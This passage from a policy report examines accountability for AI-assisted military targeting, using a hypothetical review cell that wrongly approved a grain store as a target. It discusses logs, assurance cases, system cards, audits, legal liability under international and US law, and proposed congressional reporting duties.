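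Keeping such records creates risks. An enemy who stole this log would learn what the force can see and which disguises work. The log may also contain data on thousands of civilians. Reviewers who expect a prosecutor to read their reasons may write as little as possible. Developers may train the next version on past approvals, so that every grain store the cell wrongly approved as a target becomes a training example of an ammunition store. Separate storage, limited access and fixed deletion dates reduce these risks. But a deletion date should not fall before an inquiry could reasonably begin, and reports of civilian deaths sometimes take months to reach anyone who can act on them.

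### Assurance cases and system cards

A log shows what happened. An assurance case sets out beforehand why anyone should expect the arrangement to work. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in stated conditions. For the review cell, the main claim might be that four trained reviewers, using version 4.2 in Area North at no more than 18 nominations an hour, catch at least 90% of wrong nominations. Four smaller claims support it:

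1. Reviewers have ten working minutes for each nomination. *Evidence:* timed shifts.
2. In ten minutes they catch at least 90% of errors. *Evidence:* an exercise in which they missed two of 61 planted errors.
3. The exercise resembled the real work. *Evidence:* a comparison of terrain, shift lengths and kinds of error.
4. Somebody will notice if any of this stops being true. *Evidence:* a named officer who checks the flow and the software version every day and can stop the system.

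A sceptic can challenge each step separately, and the third is usually the weakest. The example also gives the inspector a firm finding about the strike. Once the limit rose to 60, the first claim was false and the exercise no longer supported the second, so the headquarters had no evidence that its reviewers could do their job in the conditions it had ordered. This finding doesn't depend on what any reviewer was thinking.

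*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) organises this work around explicit claims and divides it into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. In the example, the headquarters did the first two properly but neglected the third.

A system card is a simpler document that describes a system without arguing that it is good enough. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, includes a template that covers legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters. According to the accompanying policy brief (CETaS, 2024), the card is needed because government bodies that outsource part of a system's development may lose direct oversight of how suppliers design and build it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* mentions two related tools, a template model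 card and sets of assurance questions, which the ministry has made available internally.

The card for targeting software needs a section on the people who use the software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, recommends that cards for general-purpose models used in defence describe the risks of over-reliance. A card for version 4.2 could state that reviewers caught half of the errors when they had three minutes each.

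Such a warning is of little use if nobody reads it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes cards that other software can read, so that a "release gate" blocks a new version if, for instance, the card lists a hazard but no action taken to address it. A headquarters could extend this idea by having the system reject a limit of 60 when the card supports only 18, unless a named officer overrides the rejection and gives a reason.

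### Who audits, and what a certificate covers

The auditor should not have built or bought the system, or been responsible for delivering it on time. That rules out the supplier and the programme manager, and probably the commander whose results depend on the software. People further from the programme are more independent but usually less able to examine the system. An outside firm may lack security clearance, and an inspector general may have no staff who understand machine learning.

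techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, a summary of an Alan Turing Institute study, lists skills gaps and barriers to sharing information among the obstacles to outside assurance, and recommends certification schemes for the firms that provide it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that Britain's assurance requirements mean little at the point of purchase if the buyers lack technical knowledge. A mixed team looks like the best compromise, with technical staff from inside the armed forces and a leader who reports to someone outside the chain of command.

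Safety assurance can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, which is similar to an assurance case, had become a paperwork exercise. The people writing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record, and the company acting as independent adviser had not checked it properly.

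AI rules could go the same way. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, worry about "box-checking" by a new Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which Congress requires to do little more than meet every three months and submit one report. They also point out that the Pentagon's new duty to assess "major" AI systems by January 2028 covers only those with at least 500 users a year. Software used only by the review cell would fall below that threshold.

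Auditors can make it harder to pass off a formality as human control by choosing the cases themselves, arriving unannounced and asking people to redo a decision instead of describing the procedure. They should also ask when a system last failed the audit. If none ever has, the audit may be too easy, although the force may also be unusually good.

Even a good audit against a technical standard can certify only that reviewers have time, independent evidence, training and the power to say no, and that they caught enough errors in a realistic test. Inspectors and courts have to examine decisions one at a time to determine whether a particular reviewer used her judgement on a particular night, or whether the expected harm to a school was excessive.

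Under Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the Pentagon could not field a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision until the head of its operational test office certified that the weapon "allows for ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency", including the ability to supervise, intervene or stop. That ability can be tested, but the bill requires means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a munition that cannot be recalled could argue that its design makes an abort switch inappropriate. Congress could close this gap by requiring a reason other than the design itself for omitting the switch.

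### What a prosecutor would have to prove

After the strike on the grain store, several people and the state itself might have to answer for it, but under different rules.

| Who | What someone would have to prove | Records that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | For a war crime, that she meant to attack civilians or, before some courts, was reckless; for a military offence, neglect or disobedience | Sources she opened; the queue; her test results with ten minutes and with three |
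| Strike commander | That he knew the building was civilian, or expected clearly excessive harm | What his screen showed; earlier warnings about "passed" targets |
| Joint force commander | Criminal intent behind her own order, or failure to stop subordinates' crimes | The 18:05 order; test results and complaints that reached her |
| Developer | Deliberate help with a crime; in a civil case, a defect or a hidden danger | Known errors; version notes; warnings to the buyer |
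| State | That its forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke a legal rule | Staffing; orders; slower options it could have used |

The reviewer and the strike commander believed they were attacking an ammunition store. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an honest mistake is normally a defence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not negligence. National military law can punish lesser failings, such as skipping a required check.

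Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that she should have prevented or punished. The Cove bases its proposed after-action reviews on this doctrine, which appears in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. The prosecutor must show that subordinates committed a crime, that the superior had effective control over them, that she knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

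The doctrine is of little use here because the joint force commander's subordinates may not have committed a crime. Her reviewers made a mistake, and software is not a subordinate who can commit an offence. The case would be different if reviewers had knowingly approved houses as ammunition stores to clear the queue, and the head of the cell had told her.

Investigators would do better to examine her own order. Suppose she had received a test report showing that reviewers catch 90% of errors in ten minutes but only 50% in three. Her receipt of the report would show she knew that her order would let through five times as many wrong targets. That would be strong evidence of recklessness, but not of a wish to hit civilians, so the outcome could depend on the court. If nobody sent her the report, investigators should ask who held it back.

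The supplier's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it told the buyer. If it disclosed that version 4.2 often confuses grain stores with ammunition stores, the headquarters was responsible for deciding to use it without extra checks. If the supplier hid this, it might face a fraud claim. A charge of complicity before the International Criminal Court would require much more, since someone who aids a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it. In American civil cases over defective designs, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* gives suppliers a defence if, among other conditions, they warned the government of dangers that they knew about and it did not. Human Rights Watch argues that companies working in conflicts should carry out heightened checks under the UN's guiding principles on business, but these principles are not legally binding.

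A state can be held responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whether the reviewer, the software or the order caused the mistake. The dispute would be over whether the attack broke the law, and in particular whether the force did everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the state's obligations, but this mistake is hard to call reasonable because the order allowed only three minutes for a check that takes ten.

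The state might answer that war left no time for more review. Human Rights Watch replies that a party should not be able to use time pressure it created as an excuse. This reply is persuasive when the target is an ammunition store, but weaker when it is a launcher firing at a city, because the enemy then creates much of the pressure. The log would help a court tell these cases apart if it recorded what kind of target the reviewers believed they were looking at and what the consequences of a delay would have been.

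The victims' families would have none of these records. Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability gap" that makes it harder for victims to obtain a remedy, and links it to secrecy, suppliers' licences and opaque software. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference because the other state's exclusive control of the territory kept it from obtaining direct proof. A court could similarly allow more inference when a log is missing, but the families would first have to find a court with jurisdiction.

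### When the supervisor takes the blame

The reviewer is the easiest person to punish because her name is next to the approval, she broke a written rule, and the joint force commander can truthfully say that the ten-minute check was still required. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the reviewer absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the system and the people who chose it.

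This is worse than the responsibility gap in one respect, because the case appears to be closed. Human Rights Watch recounts that one Israeli officer reportedly said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp to Lavender's output. Punishing such an officer would not change the threshold, the quota or the software.

Some accountability rules could make this worse. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version of the 2027 defence bill would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. The requirement is useful, but it leaves out whoever set the hourly limit, accepted the test results or cut the staff.

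An inquiry can correct for this by giving five other trained reviewers the same nomination and the same outdated image, with a queue of 41 and three minutes to decide. If four of them pass it, replacing the reviewer will not prevent the next mistake, but if four reject it, she has more to explain. The investigators should also ask whether she could have refused. Her directive let any member of the cell stop the software, but she could only really do so if people who had stopped it before had not suffered for it.

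### Reporting duties in the United States

Congress has required more disclosure about autonomous weapons every year since the 2024 defence act. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the system and state the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

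This duty is in force but has gaps. A weapon can be in use for a month before Congress hears of the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon need not report extending a waiver beyond the expected period. Weapons exempt from senior review need no waiver, so they trigger no notice, and neither does software that only recommends targets.

Proposals for reporting incidents go further. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would model the repository on aviation safety reporting and include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. Read literally, that could include every wrong nomination the review cell rejects. At 60 nominations an hour, with one in ten wrong, the cell would file 144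 reports a day. It would make more sense to report new kinds of error and sudden increases in errors individually, and to summarise the rest.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, would give investigators access to logs. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it kept using the system. The text would also protect people who report in good faith, including contractors, but only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". A reviewer who reported her own mistake could still be punished based on the log. Such punishment is probably right for deliberate wrongdoing, but if commanders used the log to punish honest errors, people would soon stop reporting them.

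None of these proposals is binding yet, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them in the final bill of 8 December. That bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a section on the "availability of annual reports" from the operational test office. The office's unclassified reports had disappeared from its website by July.

### Verification between states

Human control is harder to inspect than missile silos, which an inspector can count. The same munition may wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change after an inspection. With target lists, there may be no weapon to inspect, only the people working on the lists and the time they have. After the reported Kargu-2 attack in Libya, the manufacturer's description of the weapon could not establish which mode the forces had used.

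The logs hold the best evidence, but states have good reason to hide them because they reveal intelligence sources and weaknesses. A state could also stage a careful demonstration with well-rested reviewers and then run the system differently in war. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that system cards could help outsiders interpret a system's behaviour after an accident, but concedes that these cards, too, are hard for outsiders to verify.

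States could make their claims somewhat easier to check by sending cryptographic fingerprints of their logs to a neutral body every day, without revealing the contents. If a strike were disputed, a state could then disclose the relevant entries and show that it had not changed them since. This would not detect entries that were false from the start, and a state with something to hide could refuse to disclose them, although others could draw conclusions from the refusal.

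The *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* proceedings recommend supporting the cards with joint activities such as collaborative red teaming, in which the parties look for a system's faults together. Allies who use the same software might well agree to this, but rivals would be much more reluctant because each side would learn from the tests how to defeat the other's weapons.
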